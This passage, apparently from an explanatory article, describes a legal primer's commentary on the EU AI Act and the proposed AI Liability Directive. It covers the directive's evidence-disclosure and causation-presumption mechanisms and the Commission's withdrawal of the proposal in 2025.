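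Pehlivan wrote the fifth chapter, "The EU Artificial Intelligence Act: An Introduction". Its title is almost the same as the 2024 article's, so the chapter is probably an updated version of that article. If so, Pehlivan would have had to revise the article substantially, because it came out before the final text of the law.

The second part is also an article-by-article commentary, on the AI Liability Directive, which the EU had not adopted. The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people claim compensation for damage caused by AI. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour on a scan. Under ordinary negligence rules, the patient has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. This can be very difficult if nobody outside the company that made the system can find out how it reached its result.

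The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes two ways the proposal would have helped claimants. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that a claimant suspected of causing damage. In some cases, the court could also have presumed a causal link unless the company disproved it. The proposal would not have made companies liable without fault, a kind of liability covered by a separate EU law on defective products.

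In the primer, Florence Danis, Gert-Jan Hendrix and Jasper Bellon wrote about the disclosure of evidence, and Jan De Bruyne and Victor Schollaert about the presumption. Pehlivan again wrote about the closing provisions, Articles 7 to 9. Article 7 concerned transposition, in which each member state writes the directive into its national law. Article 8 concerned entry into force, and Article 9 named the addressees, normally the member states. Nearly every EU directive ends with such provisions, which give a commentator much less to interpret than a new rule on evidence.

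The University of Vienna announced the primer on 6 February 2025. Five days later, the Commission listed the liability proposal among those it planned to withdraw, because it saw no prospect of the EU's institutions agreeing on it. The Commission published the formal withdrawal notice on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

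The proposal was already in some difficulty when the editors were preparing the book, though they could not have known the date. Work on it had stopped until the EU adopted the AI Act. In September 2024, a study for the European Parliament recommended replacing it with a broader law on liability for software, and in December members of the responsible committee disagreed about whether the EU needed common rules on the subject. But the Commission had updated the proposal in July 2024 to match the wording of the AI Act, so it was reasonable to expect negotiations to continue.

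The second part of the primer is now useful mainly as a record of what the Commission proposed and how lawyers understood it. It could become more relevant again, because the Commission said in 2025 that it would consider whether to present a revised proposal or try a different approach.
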